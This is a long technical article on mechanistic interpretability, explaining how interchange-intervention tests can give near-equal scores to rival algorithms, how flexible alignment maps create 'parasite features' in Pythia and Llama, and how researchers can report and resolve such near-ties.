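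These figures depend on leaving the second part at its original length. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales it to length 1, which they expect to make the apparent illusion larger. In this example, rescaling instead removes the apparent illusion for both h3 and the halfway direction, since the swap then gives exactly 5 for each. Their conclusion still holds, because neither version of the test singles out the halfway direction.

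More generally, they argue that earlier layers determine the directions along which activations vary, and nothing forces these to be at right angles to the directions that the next layer ignores (its null space). Some overlap with the null space is therefore normal, and they object to calling it an illusion.

Wu and colleagues also questioned the evidence from GPT-2, on the task of completing sentences with the right name. When Makelov and colleagues searched for a direction that holds the position of the name, they reached an IIA of at most 4.2% in the layers concerned, although GPT-2 gets 91.6% of the sentences right. Wu and colleagues see this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues instead measured how far the swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name. The two measures don't contradict each other, because a swap can reduce that preference considerably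 without changing the answer.

Much of the dispute is about what an alignment is supposed to show. IIA tests only whether swapping values along a direction controls the output as the algorithm implies, and the halfway direction meets that standard. But readers comparing algorithms usually want to know whether the network normally sends the number along that direction, which it does not.

### Joining two unrelated directions

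*Parasite Features* is concerned with any swap that joins two directions that the network uses separately or doesn't use at all, and it argues that the null space was never the main problem. One direction separates the inputs by some feature, and the other steers the output. The paper calls the combination a parasite feature.

One example is a made-up grammar rule in which masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are". No competent model of English follows this rule, but a model may well have one direction that separates "man" from "woman" and another that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A swap that reads from the first direction and writes to the second makes gender appear to control the verb.

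The paper proves that an invertible linear map can do this under three conditions:

1. **Steering.** The output takes one form when the state's value along the steering direction is above a threshold t, and the other form when it is below −t.
2. **Discrimination.** Along the separating direction, inputs with the feature lie above a threshold s, and inputs without it lie below −s.
3. **Sufficient separation.** The two directions are not parallel, and gap / spread > (max + t) / (2s).

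In the third condition, "max" is the largest absolute value of any state along the steering direction, and "gap" is the smallest distance between any of these absolute values and t. "Spread" is the largest difference along the separating direction between two inputs of the same kind.

Suppose s = 1, t = 1 and the spread is 0.2, while every state's steering value is between 2 and 3 or between −3 and −2. The gap is then 1 and the maximum is 3. The left side of the inequality is 5 and the right side is 2, so the condition holds. If the directions are at right angles, the map can multiply the difference it reads by 3 and write the result along the steering direction:

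- Two inputs of the same kind differ by at most 0.2, so the swap moves the state by at most 0.6, which is too little to cross a threshold.
- Two inputs of different kinds differ by more than 2, so the swap moves the state by more than 6. Even a state at −3 ends up above 3.

This argument doesn't require the network to connect the two directions. Besides the three conditions, the proof assumes that the network agrees with the algorithm before any swap. Swaps between inputs of the same kind leave the output unchanged, so the result matches the algorithm only if the original output did.

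A rotation can't amplify the difference, because it reads and writes along the same direction. The paper proves a similar theorem for rotations under stricter conditions, so they can still give misleading results, but less easily. One condition is that s must exceed max + t, which is 4 in this example, so an s of 1 is too small.

### The made-up grammar rule in Pythia

The experiments used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each map rotates the activations, then applies a linear transformation to just two of the rotated coordinates. The intervention swaps one of those two.

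The team trained such maps on 400 sentence pairs to make the subject's gender control the verb in Pythia-1b, a model with about a billion parameters. When both subjects had the same gender, the team trained the swap to change nothing. They then tested the maps on 50 new pairs. The model uses singular verbs after both "the man" and "the woman", so it doesn't follow the made-up rule on ordinary inputs, and the theorem doesn't strictly apply.

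The researchers measured, on a logarithmic scale, how much a swap raised the odds of the intended verb form over the other. The richer maps had strong effects across many layers, stronger than those of rotations. In GPT-2 Medium, though, rotations did about as well, with a best score of 2.53 against 2.46 for the richer maps. A score of 2.53 means the swap multiplied the odds by about 12. The paper leaves open whether the rotations had found parasites too.

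To see what the map had joined, they moved the model's state to points across the plane of the two coordinates and recorded the output. Masculine and feminine subjects differed along one diagonal, but the verb changed along the other. When they repeated this for real agreement, where "key" takes "is" and "keys" takes "are", each kind of input already lay in the region that produced its verb form.

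### Carrying the one in Llama

Nobody would propose the made-up grammar rule as an explanation, so finding it does no harm. The second experiment concerned an algorithm that researchers had seriously proposed for two-digit addition. It adds the ones and the tens separately, stores whether to carry a one, and if so, adds it to the tens.

Llama 3.1 8B solves over 99% of these problems, but searches using rotations had failed to find its carry variable. The richer map appeared to succeed, achieving high accuracy on 1,000 new pairs of problems after training on 34,400. In the paper's example pair, the base is 27 + 64 = 91, which carries a one, and the source is 18 + 11 = 29, which doesn't. Replacing the base's carry with the source's should change the answer from 91 to 81.

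They then removed the two coordinates from the model's activations in layer 20, where the swap worked best. If the model used them to carry, it should have become less accurate at addition.

| Part removed | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.1% |
| The two coordinates that the search found | 98.8% |
| Two random coordinates (average of 10 trials) | 99.12% |

The coordinates can control the answer, but the model hardly depends on them. This is strong but not conclusive evidence against the alignment, because other parts of a language model can sometimes compensate when researchers remove one. The result also doesn't refute the algorithm, because the model may store the carry in a form that no linear map can isolate.

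A second check used deliberately wrong rivals. The team trained the same kind of map to change the answer by a number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. If the number is 3, the swap in the example should change 91 to 88. No sensible method of addition works like this, but all nine versions scored at least 96.6%. The real hypothesis's high score was therefore weak evidence about how the model adds.

### Comparing rivals on equal terms

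A comparison between algorithms is hard to interpret unless they all use the same class of map. On the third network, A and B both score 87.5% if we let A use only single units and B use linear maps. This tie comes entirely from the unequal treatment, since A scores 100% once we allow it a rotation.

Rival algorithms also need the same number of swapped coordinates, random starts and training swaps. But equal effort doesn't guarantee an equal chance of success, as with the first-object algorithm under nonlinear maps. If one rival scores low, the researcher can run the same search on a network known to carry out that algorithm. A low score there too would suggest a problem with the search.

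The fresh swaps used for the final scores should ideally contain new words or names as well as new combinations of old ones. Such swaps exposed the nonlinear maps on the name task, but they won't catch every parasite. In another experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, *Parasite Features* trained a map to make the topic of a review control its sentiment, so that reviews of entertainment counted as positive and reviews of food as negative. The swap still multiplied the odds of the intended label by about 37 when tested with nouns and adjectives that had not appeared in training.

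Control networks show how much of a score the map can produce by itself. Suppose two rival algorithms score 90% and 88% on a trained network, but the same searches give them 85% and 50% on a network with random weights. The second has much better support despite its slightly lower score, because the first can get nearly all of its score without training the network. Random weights are a poor control for parasites, however, because a trained model may have separating and steering directions that a random one lacks. To check for parasites, a researcher can give the same search a nonsensical rival, as in the addition experiment, or remove the aligned coordinates and see whether the model still does the task.

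## If two algorithms score almost the same, can both be right?

Two algorithms can score almost the same because both describe the network correctly. But a flexible search can also give two algorithms nearly equal scores when the network uses neither. We can't tell these cases apart from the scores alone, so we need other evidence.

| Cause of the near-tie | Evidence that points to it |
|---|---|
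| Too few tests | The interval for the difference includes gaps that would matter, and more tests narrow it |
| Tests that rarely separate the rivals | The algorithms predict the same output on almost every pair, which we can check without running the network |
| A flexible alignment map | The same search gives high scores to a nonsensical algorithm, or to a network with random weights |
| Different computations on different inputs | Each rival wins clearly on its own recognizable group of inputs |
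| Two algorithms that both fit | Each rival scores near the ceiling at its own location, including on discriminating pairs, and passes the checks above |

Several causes can operate at once. It makes sense to count the discriminating pairs first, because this costs almost nothing.

More tests of the same kind help only with the first cause. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove a limit for researchers who can observe a system but not intervene on it. If two candidate models fit all the observations but disagree on 20% of the permitted interventions, any method of choosing between them has a worst-case expected error of at least 10%, however much data it uses.

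They also give an example with images of colored digits, in which the ink color depended on the digit's size. Networks trained on 60,000 of these images made no errors on new images of the same kind. When the team edited one digit at a time, the networks disagreed with labels based on the digit's shape on 26% of the edits. Labels based on color also disagreed with the shape labels on 26% of the edits. On the original images, an explanation based on shape and one based on color would have tied.

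The candidates that survive their elimination procedure can still differ too, but only on interventions outside the permitted range.

### When one algorithm is a coarser version of the other

Two algorithms are compatible if we can get one by leaving out or merging steps of the other. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same condition for two algorithms as for an algorithm and a network, which is that the two must agree under every matched intervention.

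Geiger and colleagues give an example in their 2025 paper on computational explanation. The task is hierarchical equality with four true-or-false inputs. Four units in the network's first hidden layer compute

x1 − x2, x2 − x1, x3 − x4 and x4 − x3,

with any negative result replaced by 0. If x1 and x2 match, the first two units are both 0. Otherwise one of them is 1. A coarser algorithm merges these two units into a single variable, "the first pair matches", and merges the other two in the same way. It leaves out the next layer entirely. The network's arithmetic and the coarser algorithm are both correct descriptions, and neither is a reason to doubt the other.

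In one row of the results from the 2023 equality contest, "both equalities" and "left equality" each scored 99%. Both can be right, because "left equality" just leaves out one of the variables in "both equalities". Which one to use depends on how much detail we need.

When two algorithms are compatible, a small lead for either one is weak evidence that it describes the network better, because the more detailed one is also tested on its extra variables, and those tests may be easier or harder than the ones the two share.

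*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* points out that, at the extreme, every circuit is an interpretation of itself, although "this is not very useful".

### When the algorithms have different intermediate steps

Algorithms A and B for the running task are not related in this way. B's variables b and c are both true on the inputs (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), but A's variable a is true only on the first, so we cannot work out a from b and c. We also cannot work out b from a, because a is false on both (0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0), while b is true only on the second.

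A single network can still contain both sets of steps. Wu and colleagues show how this can happen with the three-unit network that copies a number x. They rewrite it in rotated coordinates, in which its output becomes

x − x + x.

With a base of 1 and a source of 5, swapping the first term gives 5 − 1 + 1 = 5, and swapping the third gives 1 − 1 + 5 = 5. Both terms therefore appear to be the place where the network stores x.

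We can use the same pattern to build a network that carries out both A and B:

- Unit P computes a, and unit Y1 computes a OR o3.
- Units Q and R compute b and c, and unit Y2 computes b AND c.
- Unit Y3 outputs 1 when o1 + o2 + 2·o3 is at least 2, which gives the answer in one step.
- The network outputs 1 when Y1 + Y2 − Y3 is at least 1.

In an ordinary run, Y1, Y2 and Y3 are equal, so the network gives the right answer. Swapping P makes Y2 and Y3 cancel, and the output is what A implies. Swapping Q, R or both makes Y1 and Y3 cancel, and the output is what B implies. A matches the network on all 64 of its swaps, and B on all 640 of its swaps.

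We can see what is going on by scoring both algorithms at both locations, with one variable for each:

| Claim | Swapping P | Swapping Q |
|---|---|---|
| The unit plays a (algorithm A) | 100% | 68.75% |
| The unit plays b (algorithm B) | 68.75% | 100% |

Each algorithm scores perfectly at its own location and scores lower than its rival at the other. The alignment uses no learned map, so it didn't produce the tie.

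Swapping in both branches at once shows how they combine. The output differs from the base's ordinary answer if either Y1 or Y2 changes. Neither A nor B describes this, because neither includes the other branch. A full description of the network includes both algorithms and the rule that combines them. This network uses both A and B, so it is false to say that it uses A and not B.

### How many explanations can pass perfectly?

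Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and the assumptions leave only one possible value for it. Similarly, an explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets the chosen criteria. *Parasite Features* lists non-identifiability as a known problem in interpretability research, since a search may find that one network implements many algorithms.

In a network with only a few units, we can check every candidate. For the network above, we can ask about circuits, algorithms, locations and the meanings of individual units.

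Keeping one or more of Y1, Y2 and Y3 and fixing the others at 0 gives seven possible circuits. Four of them give the right answer on all eight inputs: Y1 alone, Y2 alone, Y1 with Y2, and all three.

**Algorithms.** A and B both score 100%.

Suppose an algorithm stores only the final answer and then outputs it. If we test the same seven groups of units as possible locations of that answer in the network, the same four score 100%.

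**Meanings.** As in the network built for A, P fits the opposite of a as well as a itself.

An algorithm might store any of 256 variables, one for each way to label the eight inputs true or false. Given a suitable final step, eight of them (a, b, c, y and their opposites) fit one of the units P, Q, R, Y1 and Y2 perfectly. The test therefore rules out the other 248 but does not narrow the list to one.

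A perfect score doesn't show that an algorithm is the only correct explanation, because interchange intervention accuracy compares the network with one algorithm under one alignment. A different algorithm could also match the network at a different location. To claim uniqueness, a researcher would have to show separately that every rival fails, which is possible for eight inputs and a few units but not for a language model.

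These counts come from a network designed to be redundant, so they don't show how common such ties are in trained networks.

### Do more alignments reduce the number of explanations?

Wu and colleagues write that sufficiently complex networks probably have "multiple distinct fully correct abstractions". They also expect accurate abstractions to be more common when the network is complex and the algorithm is simple, which makes sense because a simple algorithm can be wrong in fewer ways. For example, an algorithm that only stores the answer fitted four locations in the network above.

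Wu and colleagues make a related criticism of Makelov and colleagues' experiment on factual recall, which searched for a direction using a single pair of facts. The algorithm being tested amounted to "return the source's answer after the swap", and Wu and colleagues suspect that many directions would satisfy it. They recommend training the search on many examples and testing it on others.

They propose aligning more parts of the network to reduce the number of explanations. In the copying network, the original second unit is always 0, so swapping it changes nothing. In the rotated coordinates, swapping the second term gives 1 − 5 + 1 = −3. A description that covers all three parts must therefore specify which coordinates it uses.

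This checks completeness, but it doesn't necessarily rule out one of the two algorithms. The original and rotated versions are the same network written in two ways, so neither is false. In the network that carries out both A and B, aligning more units leads to a larger algorithm that contains both. That is better than choosing one arbitrarily, but the larger algorithm is harder to understand.

### Two sufficient branches

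Two algorithms can also both be present without either getting a perfect score. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) warns that counterfactual tests work poorly when several causes are each enough to produce the same effect, so researchers may miss some of those causes.

Removing Y3 from the network above creates this problem. The output is now Y1 OR Y2, which is still right on all eight inputs. But if a swap changes Y1 from 1 to 0, Y2 keeps the output at 1.

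- For the claim that P plays a, this happens when the base is (1, 1, 0) and a is false on the source. Six swaps fail, and the score is 58/64, or about 91%.
- For the claim that Q plays b, it happens for the five bases with the answer 1 and the two sources on which b is false. Ten swaps fail, and the score is 54/64, or about 84%.

The network carries out every step of both A and B, and the two branches have equal influence on the output. A leads by 6 points because the other branch hides changes to Q more often than changes to P. Someone who saw only these scores might wrongly conclude that A approximates the network slightly better than B does.

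We can detect a backup of this kind by switching off one branch and scoring the other again. With Y2 fixed at 0, A scores 100%, and with Y1 fixed at 0, B scores 100%. If the network used only one of the algorithms, switching off the other's supposed branch wouldn't improve the score in this way. In a language model it is harder to know which parts to switch off.

### Translating one algorithm into another

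The comparison between A and B assumes that each variable corresponds to a definite part of the network. Geiger and colleagues use a looser standard, called abstraction under translation, in which we can first describe the network with a different set of variables, as long as we can always convert back, and then group those variables into the algorithm's steps.

They illustrate it with two circuits for the four-input equality task. The two-step circuit computes

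left = (x1 matches x2), right = (x3 matches x4), answer = (left equals right).

The direct circuit also computes left, but it works out the answer from all four inputs in one step and never uses left to do so.

A plain swap distinguishes the two. If the base is (1, 1, 0, 0), where both pairs match, and the source is (1, 0, 0, 0), where the left pair doesn't, replacing left with its source value should change the two-step circuit's answer from true to false, but it changes nothing in the direct circuit. Over all 256 pairs of inputs, the claim that the direct circuit carries out the two-step algorithm scores 50%, the same as its no-change baseline.

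Now describe the direct circuit with the variables left and right, where right is true if left equals the answer. This loses no information, because we can recover the answer by checking whether left equals right. For the same base and source:

1. Translate the base state. Left is true and the answer is true, so right is true.
2. Replace left with the source's value, false, and keep right as it is.
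3. Translate back. Left and right now differ, so the answer becomes false.

This matches the two-step circuit, as it does for every other pair, and the score rises from 50% to 100%. By this standard, the direct circuit implements the two-step algorithm.

The obvious objection is that the comparison of left with right happens when we translate back, not inside the direct circuit. The swap also overwrites the answer as well as left. Restricting the search to linear maps would exclude this translation, which isn't linear, but a researcher would need a reason to think that linear maps are the right ones.

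### Is this enough to explain one fixed behavior?

Geiger and colleagues recognize that many people would deny that the direct circuit implements the two-step algorithm. They argue that this intuition is about what makes a good explanation. For explaining one precisely defined behavior of one system at one time, they find it hard to see what we could want beyond the translation, which shows us how to control the system and what would happen under every intervention that the algorithm describes. They take the same position on the theorem that, with unrestricted maps, every algorithm for a task fits every sufficiently large network that solves it.

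Their argument is strong if explaining a behavior means being able to control it, but weaker if we also want to know what the network depends on when nobody intervenes. In the addition experiment with Llama, swapping two coordinates controlled the carry, but removing them hardly affected the model's accuracy. Asking what would happen without a given part is a question about the same fixed behavior, and two algorithms that give equally good control can imply different answers.

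*Parasite Features* takes the opposing view that matching the algorithm under intervention is necessary for a faithful explanation but not sufficient. Its hypothetical example is a copy of a language model with one added neuron, which records the gender of the subject and has no outgoing connections. The copy gives the same output as the original on every input. Yet a suitable map can join the new neuron to the direction that controls the verb, so that the copy seems to follow the made-up grammar rule, even though it would be odd if adding a disconnected neuron gave the model a new way to choose verbs.

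This example doesn't quite refute Geiger and colleagues' position, because exact abstraction also requires agreement on ordinary inputs, where the made-up rule fails. But a similar combination would meet their definition if the rule happened to match the model's ordinary outputs. They would then have to say that the model implements the rule but the rule explains little.

Geiger and colleagues suggest we might also want an algorithm's description of a system to generalize. This matters because researchers see only a small sample of a system's behavior, they often want to predict the effects of further training, and most tasks have no precise boundary. Suppose a child can do the equality task with shapes and faces and can also tell an upward arrow from a downward one. If the child judges each pair separately, the same method should work when arrows replace the faces. If it doesn't, the child's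 internal state represented sameness only within a limited domain. Geiger and colleagues cite similar evidence from language models, where locating an algorithm's variables helped predict whether a model would answer correctly on variants of a task, such as a price check in another currency.

Generalization can break a tie only if the rival algorithms imply different results in the new situation. A and B both solve all eight inputs, so no further input of the same type can separate them, but further training might. Suppose the guard's button is disconnected, and we retrain the network to ignore o3. Retraining has to remove one connection from o3 if the network carries out A, and two if it carries out B. If training weakened the connection to b first, a network that carries out B would for a time open the door for (1, 0, 1) but not for (0, 1, 1). This would be suggestive evidence at best,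 because gradient descent may not proceed so neatly.

### Tests on a limited set of inputs

The LessWrong post *A small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* argues that swaps can identify the wrong cause even in a very simple model. The model has two inputs, X1 and X2. An intermediate variable X3 copies X1, the output copies X3, and X2 does not affect the output. We consider only the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1).

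The proposed algorithm is a chain in which an input determines an intermediate variable, which determines the output. Suppose we align the chain's input with X2, the wrong input, and its intermediate variable with X3. On each of the two inputs, we can leave X3 alone, set it to 0 or set it to 1, and all six results match the algorithm. An explanation in which the output comes from X2 therefore passes the test. On the new input (1, 0), this explanation implies an output of 0, but the model outputs 1.

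One reader replied that explanations that hold only on a narrow set of inputs are still useful, but that we should state the condition, which here is that X1 equals X2. The post's author agreed that adding the condition would make the predictions correct, but denied that it would make the explanation a good account of the mechanism. Another reader pointed out that for any explanation, we can invent a model that matches it on the tested inputs but not elsewhere. The author accepted this too, but said the post was about misdescribing the mechanism, not mainly about failing to generalize.

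The example shows that the six tests can't establish that X2 causes the output. They never change X2 without changing X1, so they provide no evidence about which of the two matters. The causal claim implies something about (0, 1), an input nobody has tested. Adding the condition corrects the predictions but leaves the causal claim unsupported.

The same confusion can arise in a realistic dataset. Suppose every test sentence is about "the man" or "the women". The rule that gender determines the verb then matches all of the model's ordinary outputs. It also correctly predicts how the verb changes when the direction that holds grammatical number is swapped, so gender and number tie at 100%. A single sentence about "the woman" would distinguish the two rules, because they predict different verbs for it.

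The post calls the puzzle a fundamental limitation with no easy fix. That seems too strong for cases like these, because we can run the model on (1, 0) or on "the woman". The claim is more convincing where we can't construct inputs that separate the two algorithms, or where nobody has noticed that two features always occur together.

### Is a small lead evidence of truth?

Wu and colleagues share the usual view that the higher an algorithm's IIA, the more safely it can be used in place of the network. But the algorithm that better approximates the network isn't necessarily the one the network uses. In the network with two sufficient branches, A scored 6 points higher than B although both were fully present. In the earlier network whose hidden unit copies o1, either of two false claims could score higher than the other, depending on how often o3 was true.

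The discriminating pairs show more clearly what a lead means. Suppose we test two algorithms on the same 1,000 swaps, with true-or-false outputs, and they disagree on 40. On the other 960, both match the network 912 times, or 95%. Here are two ways in which the first algorithm could be ahead:

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First algorithm's matches on the 40 discriminating pairs | 38 | 30 |
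| Second algorithm's matches on the 40 discriminating pairs | 2 | 10 |
| First algorithm's score | 95.0% | 94.2% |
| Second algorithm's score | 91.4% | 92.2% |
| Lead | 3.6 points | 2.0 points |

In case 1, the first algorithm does as well on the discriminating pairs as on the rest. We would expect this if it described the network correctly and its remaining failures came from something else, such as a slightly inaccurate alignment. In case 2, it matches only 75% of the discriminating pairs, compared with 95% of the rest. It describes the network better than its rival does, but it is probably wrong about something too. Its overall lead is similar in both cases, so we could not have learned this from the overall scores.

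The comparison assumes that the discriminating pairs are about as difficult for the network as the other pairs. If the discriminating pairs mostly involve rare inputs, even a correct algorithm could score lower on them, so we should compare them with pairs that use similar inputs.

An algorithm can also score higher by including the network's mistakes, like the earlier comparison algorithm with one exception built in. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simple version might still explain more if the larger system tends to correct the exception as an error. We can test this by training the network further. If the exception disappears, the simple algorithm was the better guide to what the network would become, despite its lower score beforehand.

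## How should a near-tie be reported?

Researchers who compare two algorithms have the result of every swap, but their readers often see only two percentages. If the percentages are close, readers need more information to judge whether the algorithms fit equally well or the tests couldn't distinguish between them.

### What a reader needs to know

The table lists what to report, the mistake each item helps prevent, and how fully Asiaee's proposed reporting checklist for intervention experiments covers that item.

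| What to report | Mistake it helps to prevent | In Asiaee's checklist? |
|---|---|---|
| Every rival tested, including those that did badly | Taking the best of a few candidates for the only possible one | Partly: a correction for the number of candidates |
| The input distribution and the intervention distribution | Applying a score to inputs or swaps that nobody tested | Yes |
| The permitted alignments and the search effort for each rival | Crediting an algorithm with a lead that came from a better search | No |
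| The no-change baseline and scores on control networks | Being impressed by a score that a useless part would also get | No |
| The paired difference, its uncertainty, and the smallest difference that matters | Treating noise as a lead, or a trivial lead as important | Partly: an interval for each score |
| The number of discriminating pairs and each rival's matches on them | Concluding that two rivals are equally good when the tests could hardly separate them | No |

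Almost any algorithm can score best when compared with only a few weak rivals. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) emphasizes that several distinct circuits may produce the same behavior. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) describes a search that finds different circuits for the same task by penalizing overlap between them. Researchers could search for rival algorithms just as deliberately.

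They will still miss some, so it helps to publish the base, the source and the network's output for every swap. A reader can then score a new algorithm without running the network, as long as the new algorithm's variable is aligned with the same part of the network. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) similarly calls for machine-readable results so that software can recompute the scores.

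Readers also need to know which alignments the search allowed, regardless of whether the scores are high or low. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* argues that without some restriction on alignments, any two circuits with superfluous parts would count as equivalent. But a restriction that is too narrow can make a correct algorithm score badly.

Researchers should fix the smallest difference that matters before anyone sees the scores. As *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) explains, a claim that misses a numerical threshold set in advance has failed, and researchers can't quietly replace it with a weaker claim.

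### How this compares with existing proposals

Asiaee's checklist has four items. Researchers should state the two distributions and the score, report a confidence sequence, disclose any sampling that favors likely failures (and weight the results to correct for it), and either correct for multiple comparisons or say that they haven't. The checklist omits the main text's recommendation to compare rivals on the same tests.

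The paper recommends showing intervals corrected for multiple comparisons, but its table of 12 compressed digit classifiers under severe swaps gives a half-width of 0.046, which is the uncorrected value for 5,000 tests. Correcting for 12 candidates would widen this only to about 0.049, so there is little reason to omit the correction.

A report of a near-tie should include results from at least one distribution made up mostly of discriminating pairs. Asiaee's advice to report results under both weak and strong interventions is not enough, because stronger swaps don't necessarily separate two algorithms.

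As Asiaee acknowledges, an interval shows how precisely researchers have measured a score. It doesn't show that the explanation captures the network's causal structure. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, address this second problem. They want researchers who make a causal claim to:

- say that the claim is causal
- name the strategy that supports it
- list its assumptions
- test at least one of them
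- explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed.

One of the assumptions listed for causal abstraction is that the search finds genuine alignments and not statistical artifacts. Running the same search on a nonsensical rival algorithm is a good way to test this.

Lin and Liu support their proposal with two audits, which found no paper with a section on these assumptions. This evidence is limited. In the first audit, one person coded ten hand-picked papers, six of which discussed the assumptions in part. In the second, two people coded 30 papers from their titles, abstracts and publication details, which were unlikely to show whether the body had such a section. They agreed on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions only 57% of the time. But the proposal doesn't depend on these counts, because readers need the assumptions however many papers omit them.

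### A specimen report

Suppose a researcher draws 2,000 independent pairs of base and source for the running task, using the skewed inputs from earlier, in which o3 is true 90% of the time. The researcher swaps the hidden unit P and compares the claims "P plays a" and "P plays b", with no search and a margin of 5 points set beforehand.

The table shows the expected results for two of the hand-built networks from earlier; results from a real sample would differ slightly. In one network, P computes o1 AND o2, as algorithm A requires. In the other, P only copies o1, so both claims are false.

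| | P computes o1 AND o2 | P copies o1 |
|---|---|---|
| "P plays a": matches in 2,000 | 2,000 (100%) | 1,950 (97.5%) |
| "P plays b": matches in 2,000 | 1,815 (90.75%) | 1,865 (93.25%) |
| Paired difference, with 95% margin of error | 9.25 ± 1.3 points | 4.25 ± 1.3 points |
| Discriminating pairs | 185 | 185 |
| "P plays a": matches on those 185 | 185 | 135 |
| "P plays b": matches on those 185 | 0 | 50 |

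All four scores are above 90%, and the no-change baselines are 96.25% for a and 93% for b. The overall scores are therefore weak evidence about either network, but the last two rows clearly distinguish the cases.

The 135 matches in the second network still look like fairly good support for a. To check, we can sort the 185 pairs by their base inputs and include the results for a unit that has no effect on the output. Each cell gives the number of matches for a, then for b.

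| Base inputs | Pairs | P computes o1 AND o2 | P copies o1 | Unit with no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 = 1 | 90 | 90 and 0 | 90 and 0 | 90 and 0 |
| o3 = 0, o2 = 1 | 70 | 70 and 0 | 45 and 25 | 35 and 35 |
| o3 = 0, o2 = 0 | 25 | 25 and 0 | 0 and 25 | 0 and 25 |
| Total | 185 | 185 and 0 | 135 and 50 | 125 and 60 |

A disconnected unit would match a on 125 of the discriminating pairs, so matching on 135 is weak evidence. Nearly half of these pairs have o3 = 1 on the base, where the door opens regardless of P. The claim about a also fails on all 25 pairs in the third row. Li and colleagues recommend this kind of breakdown instead of a single overall score.

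For the first network, a careful author might write:

> The network matched "P plays a" on all 2,000 swaps and "P plays b" on 1,815. The claims differ only on the other 185 swaps, where the network matched a, so we reject the claim that P plays b. We tested no other claims about P.

For the second:

> "P plays a" scored 4.25 points higher than "P plays b", which is within our margin of 5 points. On the 185 swaps where the two claims predict different outputs, "P plays a" was right on 135, but it would be right on about 125 even if P had no effect. Each claim fails on a recognizable group of inputs, so we do not conclude that P plays either variable.

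### Three ways to state the conclusion

The simplest option is to name the algorithm with the highest score. This is reasonable if someone has to choose one algorithm to work with, but it can mislead readers who want to know how the network works. In the second network above, A has the highest score, although P doesn't compute a.

A second option is to list every rival within a stated margin of the best score. This has a precedent in machine learning, where many different trained models often perform about equally well. Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) defines the Rashomon set as all models whose loss is within a chosen tolerance of the best loss observed. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), earlier work found that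 these sets are large in practice and that a feature's importance varies a lot between models in the same set.

The comparison has limits. Any model in a Rashomon set could be used because they all perform well, but rival algorithms are competing claims about one network, and all of them may be false.

The list also depends on the margin. For the price check in Alpaca, a margin of 5 points keeps the two boundary algorithms, which score 90% and 86%, while a margin of 20 points keeps all four. To allow for sampling noise, a researcher can remove a rival only when the whole interval for the gap between its score and the leader's lies beyond the margin. Too few tests will then produce a long list, which readers can take as a sign of weak evidence.

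The third option is to state only what the remaining rivals agree on. Both boundary algorithms for Alpaca check whether the amount is above the lower bound, so they support the conclusion that Alpaca makes this check. It remains open whether Alpaca also stores a separate check of the upper bound. If all four algorithms remained, they would agree on little beyond the correct answers.

This option can give a correct conclusion even when every rival is wrong. In the network where P copies o1, the two claims imply the same output on 1,815 of the 2,000 swaps, and that output is correct on all 1,815. For example, both imply that if o1 and o2 are true on the source, the door opens whenever o2 or o3 is true on the base.

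Rival algorithms may share a mistake, so their agreement alone is not evidence that they are right. In the network that always outputs 1, both claims are wrong wherever they predict 0. The researcher should also report how often the network matches the shared predictions.

For most near-ties, it is best to combine the second and third options by listing the remaining rivals, describing what they have in common, and naming a winner only if the discriminating pairs support one. If each rival fits its own recognizable group of inputs, a combined model of the kind Pîslar and colleagues propose may describe the network better than any single rival.

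### Certifying that the remaining rivals agree

In September 2026, Khanzadeh and colleagues turned the third option into a formal guarantee. It applies when their elimination procedure, described earlier, stops because no permitted intervention up to a chosen cost separates the remaining candidates.

The guarantee holds if the true description is among the candidates. Correct results never eliminate it, so it is still there at the end. All the remaining candidates agree on the permitted interventions, so they all agree with the true description there. The certificate doesn't identify which candidate is true, and the candidates may still differ on interventions outside the permitted set.

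The guarantee requires several assumptions:

- The true description is among the candidates.
- The observed results are exact, or have a known maximum error.
- The procedure checks every remaining candidate, not just a sample of them.

The main experiments used images of three colored digits. The first digit was a pointer that selected the left digit if it was below 5 and the right digit otherwise. The answer was 1 if the selected digit was at least 5. The candidate algorithms differed in how the network's response to each digit depended on that digit's shape and color. An intervention could recolor a digit, with a penalty equal to the change on a scale from green (0) to red (1). It could also replace a digit below 5 with one that was at least 5, or the reverse, with a penalty of 1.

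The team tested 18 networks on ten images each. The candidates included the true description for 96% of the images, not counting three networks built to violate that assumption. For those images, all 1,728 runs gave a correct certificate, meaning that every remaining candidate predicted the network's output probability to within 0.05 for every permitted intervention. For the other 4%, where the candidates did not include the true description, 12% of the certificates were wrong.

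### Does the guarantee apply to trained networks?

The main difficulty is that the procedure can miss a mistake that all the candidates share, as the three networks built to violate the assumption show. Each has a unit that supposedly holds the network's reading of the pointer digit, but the network bypasses it, so forcing the unit to a new value changes nothing. Every candidate implies that the unit matters, and the procedure tests only interventions on which the candidates disagree. When the team allowed interventions on the unit and a total cost of up to 1, 97% of the runs ended with a wrong certificate.

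The same thing can happen in the running task. Suppose P copies o1, but the only candidates are "P plays a" and "P plays b". For the swap with base (1, 0, 0) and source (1, 1, 0), the first candidate implies an output of 1 and the second implies 0. The network outputs 0, so we discard the first. The procedure then stops and certifies the second, although it is wrong on 12 of the 64 possible swaps.

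If the candidates had included "P copies o1", one more swap would have decided between it and b. With the base (0, 1, 0) and the source (0, 0, 1), b implies 1 and the copy implies 0.

Khanzadeh and colleagues recommend running extra random interventions to catch false certificates. The number needed depends on how often the remaining candidates fail. For a 5% failure rate, about 60 interventions give 95% confidence. In the running task, 20 random swaps would have a 98% chance of exposing the false certificate for b if all inputs are equally common, but only a 75% chance if o3 is true 90% of the time.

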